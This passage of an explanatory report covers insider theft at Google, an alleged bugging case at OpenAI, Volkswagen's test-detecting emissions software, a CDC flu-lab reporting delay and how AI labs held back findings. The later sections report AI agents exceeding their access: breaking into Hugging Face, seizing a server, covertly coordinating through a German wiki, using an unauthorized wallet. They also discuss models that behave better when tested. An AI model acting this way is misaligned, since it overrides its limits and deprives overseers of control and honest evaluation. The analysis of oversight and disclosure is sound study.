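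The argument about the 160,000 people failed in court, but a security team should still take it seriously. According to the indictment, Google limited access to the trade secrets to employees whose work required it. The defense said many of the documents were open to most of the company. The jury evidently thought Google had taken reasonable measures to protect its secrets, which is all the law requires, but such measures can still let far more people read a secret than need to.

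The espionage verdicts failed because the charged thefts ended in April 2023, while the prosecutors' evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese government bodies dated from September 2023 and later. Prosecutors replied that a reasonable jury could conclude he'd had the plan since May 2022. Chhabria called this "too great a leap," according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

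Prosecutors then pointed to Ding's December 2023 download, which he made after he had been in touch with those bodies. The judge answered that Ding had already stolen the documents, so moving them to another device was hardly a new theft. He also said that prosecutors hadn't presented the download to the jury as a theft.

In June 2026 Chhabria refused to order a new trial. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes his finding of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts but left the seven theft convictions in place. The courts have therefore established that Ding, an insider, stole AI secrets for his own business, but not that he spied for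 China.

Chhabria sentenced Ding on September 1 to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a fine. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

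Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years, and other engineers have received longer sentences for stealing trade secrets. Chenguang Gong, who transferred more than 3,600 files from a company that developed missile-detection technology, received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. Anthony Levandowski, who took secrets from Google's self-driving car program, received 18 months, according to the department, although President Trump later pardoned him. These comparisons are rough, since Gong's files had military uses and he pleaded guilty. But Ding's sentence is weak evidence that stealing AI secrets brings unusually heavy punishment.

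The US government continued to act against Ding's business contacts after the acquittal. On October 19, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The law the department used covers foreigners who benefit from a significant theft of trade secrets as well as those who take part in one. Sanctions don't require a criminal conviction, so they aren't evidence that MiraclePlus knew what Ding had done. At trial, prosecutors had described MiraclePlus as one of the parties he deceived.

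### The recording device at OpenAI

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On September 30, 2026, according to the US Department of Justice, staff found an audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI concluded the recorder had been there since about September 28. The recorder's contents were encrypted.

OpenAI traced the device within days. It says it used its own AI models to work out what the device was and where it came from, and that this identified the employee who planted it. Camera footage also showed Alfozan near the room on several dates before the discovery, although he had no authority to enter it or join meetings there. Being near a room in one's own workplace is weak evidence by itself, and OpenAI hasn't publicly explained how its models connected the device to him.

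OpenAI also says it has evidence that he planned to place devices in other parts of the building (Associated Press, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device*, 2026). On October 5, investigators allegedly found a second device in an unattended bag (Constantin, *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, 2026).

The FBI arrested Alfozan on October 9, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. He was booked on a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia on October 12 with his wife and another family member. Prosecutors had cited his means to flee when they asked the court to keep the case sealed until the arrest. They charged him with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

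Later that month, a court ordered him to stay in custody. Prosecutors had argued he had "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia," according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. Combs has since reported his release on bond. He is contesting the case and is presumed innocent.

OpenAI said that "at this time" it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. This is reassuring about the weights, but it is a preliminary statement by the company that employed him, and it doesn't cover conversations in the room. According to the complaint, executives often met there to discuss unpublished research, product plans and the company's technical capabilities. Nobody has said publicly what the device recorded. If it worked, it could have captured spoken secrets, which limits on file access don't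 protect.

Prosecutors haven't alleged a motive or said a foreign government directed Alfozan, although officials have presented his arrest as a matter of national security and the Justice Department's counterintelligence section assisted the prosecution. The Ding case is a reason to wait for evidence. After that verdict, a senior FBI official said Ding had stolen the secrets "on behalf of China's government," but seven months later the judge found the evidence insufficient. The charge against Alfozan doesn't require a foreign connection, so a trial might establish whether he planted the device but not why.

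### How the cases fit the earlier collections

Ding's motives seem similar to those in the PERSEREC studies. He wanted a better career, and he stood to make money from a company of his own. He also seems to have wanted recognition. When an employee posted a photo of the Zhisuan team on a train, Ding replied that such pictures would "become historical photos like Google or Apple." Prosecutors told the jury that he had wanted more from his career than his own knowledge could provide.

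Ding showed few of the usual signs of distress. He owned a townhouse, had recently had a child and was close to getting his green card when he first contacted the recruiter. Nothing in the public accounts of the trial suggests debt or a quarrel with Google. A manager looking for an angry or indebted employee would probably not have suspected him. He also doesn't appear to have joined Google to steal, since he worked there for three years before the first upload.

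Only some of the other signs in his behavior would have been useful as warnings. Many engineers talk to recruiters, and many of those born in China visit the country or consider working there. The defense argued that preparing a startup while still employed is common in Silicon Valley, and it is common enough to be a poor sign of theft. Secretly running a company in Google's own line of business and having someone else scan his badge were much stronger reasons to look at the logs.

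The case also shows a weakness in CERT's advice to check what people copied in roughly the month around their resignation. Ding's main series of uploads ended on May 2, 2023, nearly eight months before he resigned, so that check would have found the 66 files Google had already noticed but missed the other 1,255 documents. His uploads began around the time he was talking to Rongshu, so the risky period started when he found another job, before he gave notice. An employer usually can't tell when that happens, but it can search further back once it has a reason for suspicion.

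Several civil suits over AI secrets also involve people moving to another company. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li in August 2025, alleging that Li copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI. OpenAI's complaint about the employee who returned to Apple is similar. Employers losing staff to a rival have an interest in making such accusations, but the timing they describe is close to what CERT found.

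Other recent prosecutions involve chips and servers. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* mentions an Nvidia employee whom Taiwanese prosecutors detained in a smuggling investigation, and a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro whom prosecutors charged over exports to China. These cases may involve insiders, but the offense is moving restricted goods across a border, so they are weak evidence of who would copy a model.

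Alfozan's case offers almost nothing to compare. His motive is unknown, so the case can't count as an example of greed, grievance or loyalty to another country. He had worked at OpenAI for about 14 months when staff found the device, and it's unknown whether he had any plan to make a recording when he joined. The public record shows ties to a foreign country, one of the signs in the Jaros study, but that would be true of any Saudi employee. The one-way ticket is more suggestive, although how much it matters depends on when and why he bought it. Prosecutors used it to argue that he might flee, not to explain the recording.

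## Two hidden dangers outside AI: Volkswagen's emissions and a US flu laboratory

Unlike Ding and Alfozan, whom prosecutors accused of acting against their employers, people who keep quiet about a danger may believe they are helping their employer. The best-documented examples come from outside AI. Engineers and managers at Volkswagen spent nine years hiding that their diesel cars polluted far more on the road than in official tests. At the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a team leader learned in 2014 that the team had shipped a deadly flu virus by mistake, and told no supervisor for a month. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to conspiracy, while the CDC blamed the delay mainly on poor judgment and unclear rules.

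### How the cars recognized a test

By the 2007 model year, new cars in the US had to meet much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of pollutants in diesel exhaust. Volkswagen was eager to sell diesel cars there. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, signed in 2017, the company admitted that supervisors in engine development had realized in 2006 that they could not design a diesel that met the new limits and still attracted enough buyers, so they had engineers write software to cheat the emissions test.

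They could do this because US regulators relied on carmakers for much of the evidence. Carmakers ran their cars through a published test and sent the results to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), along with a description of every feature that could change how the emission controls worked. The EPA would not approve a car with a "defeat device" (roughly, a feature that weakens those controls in normal driving without a good technical reason). Volkswagen left its software out of the description it sent.

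The official emissions test follows a fixed sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets a car drive in place. Volkswagen's software checked for that sequence. If the driving matched, the car ran in a mode that met the limits. Otherwise it ran with much weaker emission controls and could emit 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The engineers had borrowed the idea from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary.

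Audi's engineers also cheated with a larger engine. Its exhaust system used a mixture of urea and water to remove nitrogen oxides, and the software injected less of the mixture on the road than in the test. The car could therefore have a smaller fluid tank, which left more room in the trunk, and go longer between services. The company thought American buyers would care about both.

James Liang, an engineer in the diesel department who pleaded guilty in the US, gave a similar account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he and others built the software once they realized they couldn't meet the standard. The pressure in these admissions was commercial and technical, since the company had an important sales goal and an engine that could not legally achieve it. It's much less clear what individual engineers thought would happen to them if they refused, so this evidence doesn't show how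 many acted out of fear and how many out of ambition or loyalty. Volkswagen did acknowledge that its employees acted at least partly for the company's benefit, a motive that hardly appears in the PERSEREC spy files.

### The engineers who objected

On May 17, 2006, a Volkswagen engineer warned colleagues that Audi's software function was "pure" cycle-beating, a way to cheat the emissions test, and that they absolutely could not use it in that form in the American cars. That fall, lower-level engineers, backed by their own supervisors, took their objections to a supervisor in charge of engine development. In a November meeting, they explained what the software was for. The engine development supervisor told them to go ahead and, in substance, not to get caught.

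The team argued about the project again in October 2007, after a series of technical problems. The department's new supervisor also let the work continue, knowing that the cars could pass emissions tests only with the software.

In 2012, parts began to fail in customers' cars, and the engineers suspected the software. They thought some cars were staying in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. In July they explained this to two supervisors, one in charge of engine development and one responsible for product safety. Both told them to destroy the document they had used to explain it.

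The engineers then made the cheating more precise. Cars now started in road mode and switched to test mode only when the software detected a test. It did this partly by checking the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is on rollers. Some employees again raised concerns and asked for a decision from higher up, and a supervisor approved the change in April 2013. Volkswagen installed the new function in new cars and added it to older ones during maintenance. Employees told customers and regulators that the update was an improvement.

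These engineers took their objections to their boss and then to their boss's boss, as most employees would do first. This failed because the people who heard the objections were also responsible for getting the cars to market. Requiring two people to approve the software would have made little difference, since several senior people had already approved it. The product-safety supervisor had a different job and could have stopped it, but helped conceal it instead.

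Telling the truth also became harder at Volkswagen over time. In 2006 it would have meant delaying or redesigning a product, but by 2012 it would have meant confessing to several years of illegal sales. Someone who wants to stop a deception like this has the best chance before launch, when the finding is disappointing but isn't yet evidence of a crime.

### What the road measurements exposed

Outside researchers found the gap by testing the cars on the road rather than on the rollers. A team at West Virginia University tested three diesel vehicles for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organization. Two were Volkswagens with the software, and they emitted up to about 40 times the limit that applied in the official test.

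Volkswagen employees learned in March 2014 that researchers had found emissions were far higher on the road. Regulators did not yet know why, and the company did not admit the cause for another 17 months. Senior supervisors decided to hide the software while appearing to cooperate. Employees offered repairs that would not have fixed the problem, and in October they told the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, that driving patterns and technical issues explained the difference.

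Asking the company directly didn't help much either. In January 2015 California refused to approve Audi's new cars with the larger engine until Audi confirmed that the cars did not have the same problem. Audi employees falsely gave that assurance on March 24, and the regulator approved the cars the next day.

Regulators made more progress when they ran further tests of their own, asked more specific questions and threatened not to approve Volkswagen's 2016 models. On August 18, 2015, supervisors approved a script for a meeting with the California regulator that would have kept the software secret. At the meeting the next day, an employee disobeyed and explained that some cars controlled emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted using a defeat device on September 3. It is hard to credit either the regulators or the employee alone, because the employee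 might not have spoken without the threat to the new models, and the regulators might have needed much longer without the employee's help.

As Volkswagen prepared to admit its emissions cheating, about 40 employees at Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents. A company lawyer had told engineers that an order to preserve documents was coming and that they should check what they had. Several of them took this as a hint to delete. Investigators later recovered many of the files. An AI company investigating a suppressed test result could protect the evidence by copying the records before it tells the people who made them about the investigation, or by keeping its audit logs where those people can't change them.

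### Fines and prison sentences

Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties over roughly 590,000 American vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Connor's *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* (2025) reports that the company has put its total cost at more than €30 billion. Penalties of this size may discourage companies from starting such a scheme, but they can also give people already in one a reason to continue. In April 2014, members of Volkswagen's task force briefed the product-safety supervisor on the fines the company could face if regulators discovered the software, and the concealment went on for more than a year afterward.

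US prosecutors also indicted six executives and employees, most of whom were thought to be in Germany. Automotive Fleet lists two former heads of engine development and a product-safety supervisor among them. An indictment is an accusation, and Volkswagen's admissions in its plea agreement do not bind its managers.

A court in Braunschweig, Germany, convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud on May 26, 2025, after a trial of almost four years. Jens Hadler, who led diesel-engine development from 2007 to 2011, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former top engineer, received two years and seven months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Four Ex-VW Managers Convicted in Germany Over Diesel Scandal* (2025). The court linked Hadler to the sale of more than two million cars and Jelden to nearly three million. A former department head received a suspended sentence of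 one year and ten months.

The highest-ranking defendant, former head of development Heinz-Jakob Neusser, received the lightest sentence. He was given one year and three months, suspended, according to Asia Business Daily's *Volkswagen Emissions Scandal*. Prosecutors had asked for two to four years in prison and thought probation suitable for only one defendant, so the court was harsher on Hadler than they wanted and more lenient overall on the others. The defense had asked for three acquittals and a warning.

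Automobilwoche, a German trade publication, reported after the verdict that the four defendants consider themselves scapegoats. The case is under appeal, so the convictions aren't final. It is also unsettled whether the company's top executives knew about the illegal software. Prosecutors alleged that Martin Winterkorn, the chief executive at the time, knew about it by May 2014, but he denies any responsibility. The supervisors mentioned in Volkswagen's plea agreement all ranked below the parent company's management board.

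A trial that opened in Braunschweig on November 24, 2026, may matter more for people who know about a deception but don't carry it out. Prosecutors accuse six former managers and employees of knowing about the software and failing in their duty to stop production and sales, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Abgasaffäre*. The charges cover more than nine million vehicles, and the court has scheduled hearings until December 2028. The defendants are presumed innocent. A conviction would rest partly on their failure to act, which resembles withholding a dangerous finding much more than writing the software does.

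### A deadly strain in a mild sample

On January 17, 2014, a scientist in a CDC influenza laboratory grew a sample of H9N2, a bird flu virus that causes only mild disease in poultry. The same day, the scientist worked with two samples of H5N1, a bird flu virus that can kill both poultry and people, and some H5N1 accidentally got into the H9N2 sample.

The scientist described handling the viruses separately and cleaning the work area in between, which would have taken at least 90 minutes. According to the CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), electronic door records and a sign-out sheet showed that the scientist left 51 minutes after last opening the freezer, and that time included a compulsory shower. The scientist acknowledged rushing to get to a noon meeting but, almost six months later, couldn't remember exactly what had happened,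 and there were no written notes to check.

The whole laboratory was busy preparing data for a World Health Organization meeting on vaccines in February. Its division usually supplies between half and three-quarters of the data for that meeting.

A US Department of Agriculture laboratory in Georgia wanted H9N2 for a study of poultry vaccines, and the CDC sent it some of the contaminated virus on March 12. When the laboratory infected chickens, more died than would be expected from H9N2. Its staff analyzed the sample and found H5N1.

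| Date in 2014 | What happened | Who now knew at the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| May 23 | The poultry laboratory told the CDC team that had sent the sample, which confirmed the H5N1 the same day | The team and its leader |
| June 23 | A second CDC team reported odd results from the same virus, and the first team's leader phoned the branch chief | The branch chief and the second team |
| July 2 | The team leader told the head of the influenza division | The division director |
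| July 8 | The director met the others involved, and they agreed to report the incident | Everyone responsible within the division |
| July 9 | The division reported it | The CDC's internal office for dangerous agents and senior leaders |

The news therefore took 47 days to reach the CDC's leaders, and the team leader accounted for 31 of them. During those 31 days, the second team still had the virus it had received in February for drug tests and mouse experiments, and didn't know it was contaminated. When that team's leader finally noticed the strange results, the first suspicion was that the team itself had made a mistake.

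Nobody is known to have been exposed. Everyone who handled the virus worked in laboratories with strong enough containment for H5N1, so the mistake was less dangerous than it could have been.

### Why nobody reported it sooner

When the team leader heard about the H5N1, their first thought was that the team's error had wasted the time and resources of a colleague at the poultry laboratory. Later the leader considered the rules on dangerous agents and decided that no report was necessary, because the virus had never left laboratories built to contain it. The rules required reports of theft, loss or release, but the official guidance didn't mention sending a dangerous virus to someone without authorization. Nobody at the poultry laboratory had mentioned reporting it either.

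The branch chief, who heard about the incident a month later, focused on finding out which other teams had the virus. The chief and the team leader discussed the incident again on July 2, the first day both were in the office. The division director then wanted more information before deciding whether to report it, and the people involved couldn't all meet until July 8.

These reasons are fairly ordinary. A supervisor who wants all the facts before alerting senior management is often being sensible, and the delay could grow without any of the three deciding to hide anything. Written guidance was little help, because the division's charts for notifying managers covered exposures, injuries and illness. The team leader had completed the required training, but it included no example like this one.

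The CDC concluded that the team leader's delay did not appear deliberate, though it criticized the lack of "sound professional judgment." That conclusion deserves some caution because the agency was investigating itself, and much of its evidence about people's intentions came from interviews with them. The team leader also had a reason to stay quiet, since the team had made the error, and told a supervisor only after another team noticed something wrong.

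But hiding the mistake would have made little sense when an outside laboratory already knew about it. The branch chief and the director, who had not handled the sample, together added another 16 days to the delay. The CDC's explanation therefore seems more likely than a cover-up.

### What the CDC changed

The CDC closed the laboratory and stopped biological material from leaving its high-containment laboratories until it had approved better safety measures. It appointed a director of laboratory safety to make one person accountable across the agency. According to CIDRAP's *CDC probe of H5N1 cross-contamination reveals protocol lapses, reporting delays*, the CDC also planned an internal working group and a panel of outside advisers. These broader changes were partly a response to a separate accident with anthrax in June. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that the CDC was finalizing its report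 on that accident when its leaders learned about the flu virus.

Its recommendations for the influenza division were more specific. Scientists should keep daily records and complete a checklist for each procedure. They should test a virus for other organisms before shipping it. Training should use realistic scenarios to show which events staff must report. A different team should recheck the scientist's other samples, starting with those from the previous year. The CDC also wanted the division to drop some lower-priority work, implicitly acknowledging that checklists are of little use if staff don't have time to complete them.

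Tom Frieden, the CDC's director, called for disciplinary action against staff who knowingly broke protocol or failed to report an accident. The threat of discipline might make people report sooner, but it could also discourage someone who has already waited two weeks from coming forward. Since this delay began with a misunderstanding, clearer rules were probably the better remedy.

### How much applies to AI tests

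Better training and clearer rules might well have saved the CDC several weeks, but they would have done almost nothing at Volkswagen, where supervisors understood the rules and approved a script for evading them. Outside measurement helped in both cases because the researchers at West Virginia University and the staff of the poultry laboratory had their own results and didn't need to know whether anyone was lying.

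AI companies also test their own products, and their evaluation teams can miss a danger without hiding anything. Before shipping the H9N2, the CDC team had confirmed that the sample contained the virus it expected, but hadn't checked whether it contained anything else. An evaluation team that tests a model only for a set list of dangerous abilities could make the same mistake.

The closest parallel to the defeat device is an AI model that behaves better when it detects a test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write this behavior into their software, but an AI developer could create something similar by accident, since some models already learn to recognize tests. The employee who first noticed it would be in roughly the same position as the CDC team leader on May 23, with an unwelcome discovery and perhaps no clear rule about reporting it. If managers then told that employee to leave it out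 of the safety report, the case would start to resemble Volkswagen's more closely.

Researchers can test a car on the road without the manufacturer's help. They can question a publicly available AI model in much the same way, but not one that a company uses only internally. Companies also run most leading models on their own computers, so a company could in principle give an evaluator a different version from the one customers use. An independent evaluator would need to choose the tests, run some under realistic conditions and confirm which version it was testing.

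Emissions are also much easier to judge than most AI dangers. A car that emits 40 times the legal limit has clearly failed, yet Volkswagen argued about the reasons for 17 months. No comparable legal limit exists for how much help an AI model can give with a pathogen, so a company can more easily call a worrying result inconclusive.

The CDC also had physical evidence. Its scientists compared the stored virus's genes with those of other samples and matched the contamination to one of the two H5N1 strains from January 17. An AI test leaves no such evidence unless the company saves the model version, questions, settings and answers. With those records, another team can repeat the test far more closely than anyone could repeat that morning's work at the CDC. The records would need to include the runs that the team chose not to report, because selective reporting can mislead readers of AI tests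 as it does readers of clinical trials.

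## Findings held back by management at Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Managers at a technology company can keep a finding from the public without falsifying anything, by sending it to lawyers, delaying the paper, or deciding that an incident isn't the kind the company reports. Staff, reporters and the state of California have accused Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI of holding findings back, mostly in these ways. Much of the evidence consists of accusations, which the companies dispute. The record is most complete for OpenAI's agent incidents of 2026, because the company published dates showing what its staff had noticed and when.

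### Legal review at Meta

In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about the company's research on children in virtual reality. The employees said Meta had tightened its control of sensitive research after 2021, when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked internal studies. They said company lawyers began screening such work and sometimes changed or stopped it. The documents included advice on how researchers could reduce the legal risk of their studies. Researchers could involve lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would keep their communications confidential, or write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal."

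The most serious allegation concerns an interview in Germany. Jason Sattizahn, one of the researchers, said a teenage boy had told the team that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in Meta's virtual world. Sattizahn said a manager then ordered the team to delete the recording and notes. The newspaper reported that Meta's internal write-up mentioned a general fear of grooming among German families but left out what the boy had said.

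Meta replied that its critics had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division on social issues, including young people's safety. It also said privacy rules require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent.

Privacy may well justify deleting the recording, but it is a weaker reason for leaving out the finding. A researcher can usually write, without identifying anyone, that a participant reported an adult approaching a young sibling. The number of approved studies also doesn't show what lawyers removed from them. In the company's favor, the employees chose which documents to give Congress, and a lawyer who tells researchers not to call something illegal may only be stopping them from making legal judgments they aren't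 trained to make.

### Delay at Google DeepMind

In April 2025, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the Financial Times that Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. Former researchers said the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rival models. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 essay on why AI companies leave safety work unpublished, summarizes the article.

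A current employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked an unflattering comparison of this kind. The employee said it had also blocked a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT because publishing it would have looked like retaliation, which suggests the reviewers weren't only protecting Gemini. A person close to the company denied that it blocked papers on security flaws. DeepMind said it was committed to advancing research and that the new rules preserved its teams' ability to publish.

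The harm an embargo does depends on the paper. Delaying a paper on a new training method by six months does the public little harm, and DeepMind has an ordinary commercial reason to do it. The same delay could make a safety finding nearly useless. OpenAI was testing its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June 2026, and by mid-October a successor had replaced it as the flagship, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. At that pace, a warning about a model could appear after most customers had moved on to the next one.

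Companies outside AI labs also treat safety knowledge as an asset. In a 2025 study described in the essay, Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people who worked on self-driving cars and found them reluctant to share crash data, partly because they thought it gave their companies a competitive edge. But the essay gives more ordinary reasons for most of the unpublished work at AI companies. Good papers take a long time to write, and many useful improvements seem too small or too close to routine engineering to be worth publishing.

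### The economists who left OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous analysis and acting as an advocate for the company.

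OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered in an internal memo. He argued that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research about problems, because it puts the technology into the world. He did not argue that the company should avoid hard subjects. A spokesperson said the company had hired a chief economist and broadened its economic research, which also covered possible disruption.

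*On closed-door AI safety research* quotes a former OpenAI policy researcher who described a similar pressure, saying it was "much harder" to publish a problem without also publishing a solution. Others who have worked at OpenAI disagree about how common this is. Steven Adler, who has left the company, reported pushback on several projects that drew attention to catastrophic risks. Leo Gao, then an employee, said most of OpenAI's research on such risks does get published, but acknowledged being perhaps unusually good at ignoring pushback.

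None of these accounts identifies a particular result that OpenAI buried, and people leave research jobs for many reasons. If the accounts are right, though, managers would rarely need to forbid anything, because researchers who expect a gloomy paper to take months of argument may choose another topic, leaving no draft for anyone to find. Kwon's reasoning is also more convincing for products than for research, because a government that learned early which jobs were at risk could start preparing even if OpenAI had no remedy to offer.

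### Eight weeks of warnings before the Hugging Face disclosure

On August 26, 2026, OpenAI published a technical report that describes what its staff had noticed about its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own), and when, before the July break-in at Hugging Face. The table combines those dates with OpenAI's other announcements and press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI knew or did | What outsiders learned |
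|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No known notice |
| June 27 | An alert led on-call staff to a hacking evaluation, and they advised that it didn't need to stop | No known notice |
| July 5–7 | Staff found that agents had taken over an internal server, shut it down, and resumed hacking evaluations on July 7 | The maker of the server software heard about a flaw on July 6 |
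| July 16–17 | OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected | Hugging Face announced a break-in by unknown AI agents |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led staff to connect OpenAI's agents with the break-in | Hugging Face heard this from OpenAI on July 20 |
| July 21 | OpenAI published its first account | The public learned whose agents were responsible |
| August 5 | OpenAI staff described the incident at a security conference | The audience heard that its origins went back to early May |
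| Early September | OpenAI confirmed that its agents had also taken over a German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters had already revealed it |
| September 16 | OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new reporting procedure | The public learned about them the same day |
| Mid-October | OpenAI added four more incidents | Its public list now had 19 |

The dates up to July 20 suggest missed warnings more than a cover-up. The responders on June 27 had worked out that agents were using the server as a message board, but OpenAI wrote that in early July the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice some signs and to act on others. Something similar happened at the CDC flu laboratory, where the people who had the information didn't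 think they needed to pass it on.

OpenAI's staff reported the flaw in the server software much more quickly, a day after finding the damage. Security teams have a familiar routine for telling another company about a flaw in its product, but the staff apparently had no similar routine for telling their own leaders that a model was getting around its restrictions.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) before anyone knew whose agents had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that the agents were its own, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes. That was fast, and OpenAI published only a day after making the connection, but it made the connection with Hugging Face's help. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that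 it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. If Hugging Face had missed the attack or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might have taken much longer to realize what its agents had done.

In its first announcement, OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, and did not mention any of the signs from May and June. The company called its findings preliminary, so it may not yet have connected the earlier events. A week later it added that its models had used exposed credentials on a few other services, but that it had found nothing else as serious as the Hugging Face break-in. The activity's origins in May became public on August 5, when two staff members spoke at the Black Hat security conference, according to Fortune (2026).

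OpenAI also commissioned an outside review from METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, which together published 91 pages of findings. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13. That period is sensible for studying how the agents attacked Hugging Face but poor for studying how the company handled warnings, because staff had received the most important ones in May, June and the first days of July.

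### The German wiki and the definition of an incident

OpenAI's silence about its agents' wiki edits is harder to explain as a missed warning. In May and June 2026, the agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German programming wiki, apparently to coordinate with one another (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*). Two outside researchers found the edits in late August by searching the open web (Stan, 2026, *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout*).

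Reuters then reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about the matter for weeks and kept it hidden while dealing with the Hugging Face affair. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI said it had treated the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that a model did something its developer hadn't authorized and wouldn't have wanted. The company said it had already shared similar cases, and that it had handled Hugging Face as a security incident, which has established procedures for notifying people. A spokesperson denied that the company's lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

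The distinction is valid, since the wiki was dormant and nobody has reported serious harm from the edits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, doesn't clearly cover such a case either. It requires companies to report a serious cybersecurity breach to authorities within five days and serious harm within 15 days. The Next Web concluded that a wiki full of agents' messages fits neither category well.

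But the definition classified incidents by the damage they did, and some of the most useful warnings come from incidents that did little damage. An outside expert who heard in June that OpenAI's agents were coordinating on a public website might have asked what else they could reach. Under the definition, the company also decided whether an event was a breach or a research observation, and it did not have to tell anyone outside about a research observation.

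OpenAI acknowledged that it was "past time" to set standards for reporting misalignment and published a procedure on September 16. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes how it works. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations, generally of complex cases involving other organizations, will take longer. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers overrule their view that a case should be public.

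The procedure is a clear improvement on having none. The appeal is its weakest part, because it ends with senior leaders, and according to Reuters, leaders had kept quiet about the wiki. The slower track for cases involving other organizations is easier to defend, since early publication could expose a victim whose systems are still vulnerable. But the public may wait longest to hear about an incident like the one at Hugging Face.

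The procedure also can't speed up the disclosure of incidents that nobody has found. Three of the four cases added in October happened in June, but OpenAI learned about them only in August or September, according to Forlini. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had initially refused the request, and an automated grader didn't consistently flag this. In another, a model made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. OpenAI can't have been hiding these cases in June or July, but it had decided how closely to watch its tests. It has since extended its monitoring to all of its evaluations and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error.

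### California's complaint

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of.

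According to the state, OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties, which described selected incidents only in general terms. The state says the company also misled the public by assuring people that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight.

OpenAI responded to the lawsuit by telling CNBC that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand what its models had done, as quoted by Smalley (2026) in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. It pointed to its technical report, the independent review and its new disclosure procedure, and said it had notified the affected organizations. It also said that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would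 keep sharing information.

The reply is a better answer to the charge of general secrecy than to the specific charge that OpenAI withheld a full list of incidents from an investigator who had demanded one. OpenAI has published a lot about Hugging Face, but it could still have withheld that list.

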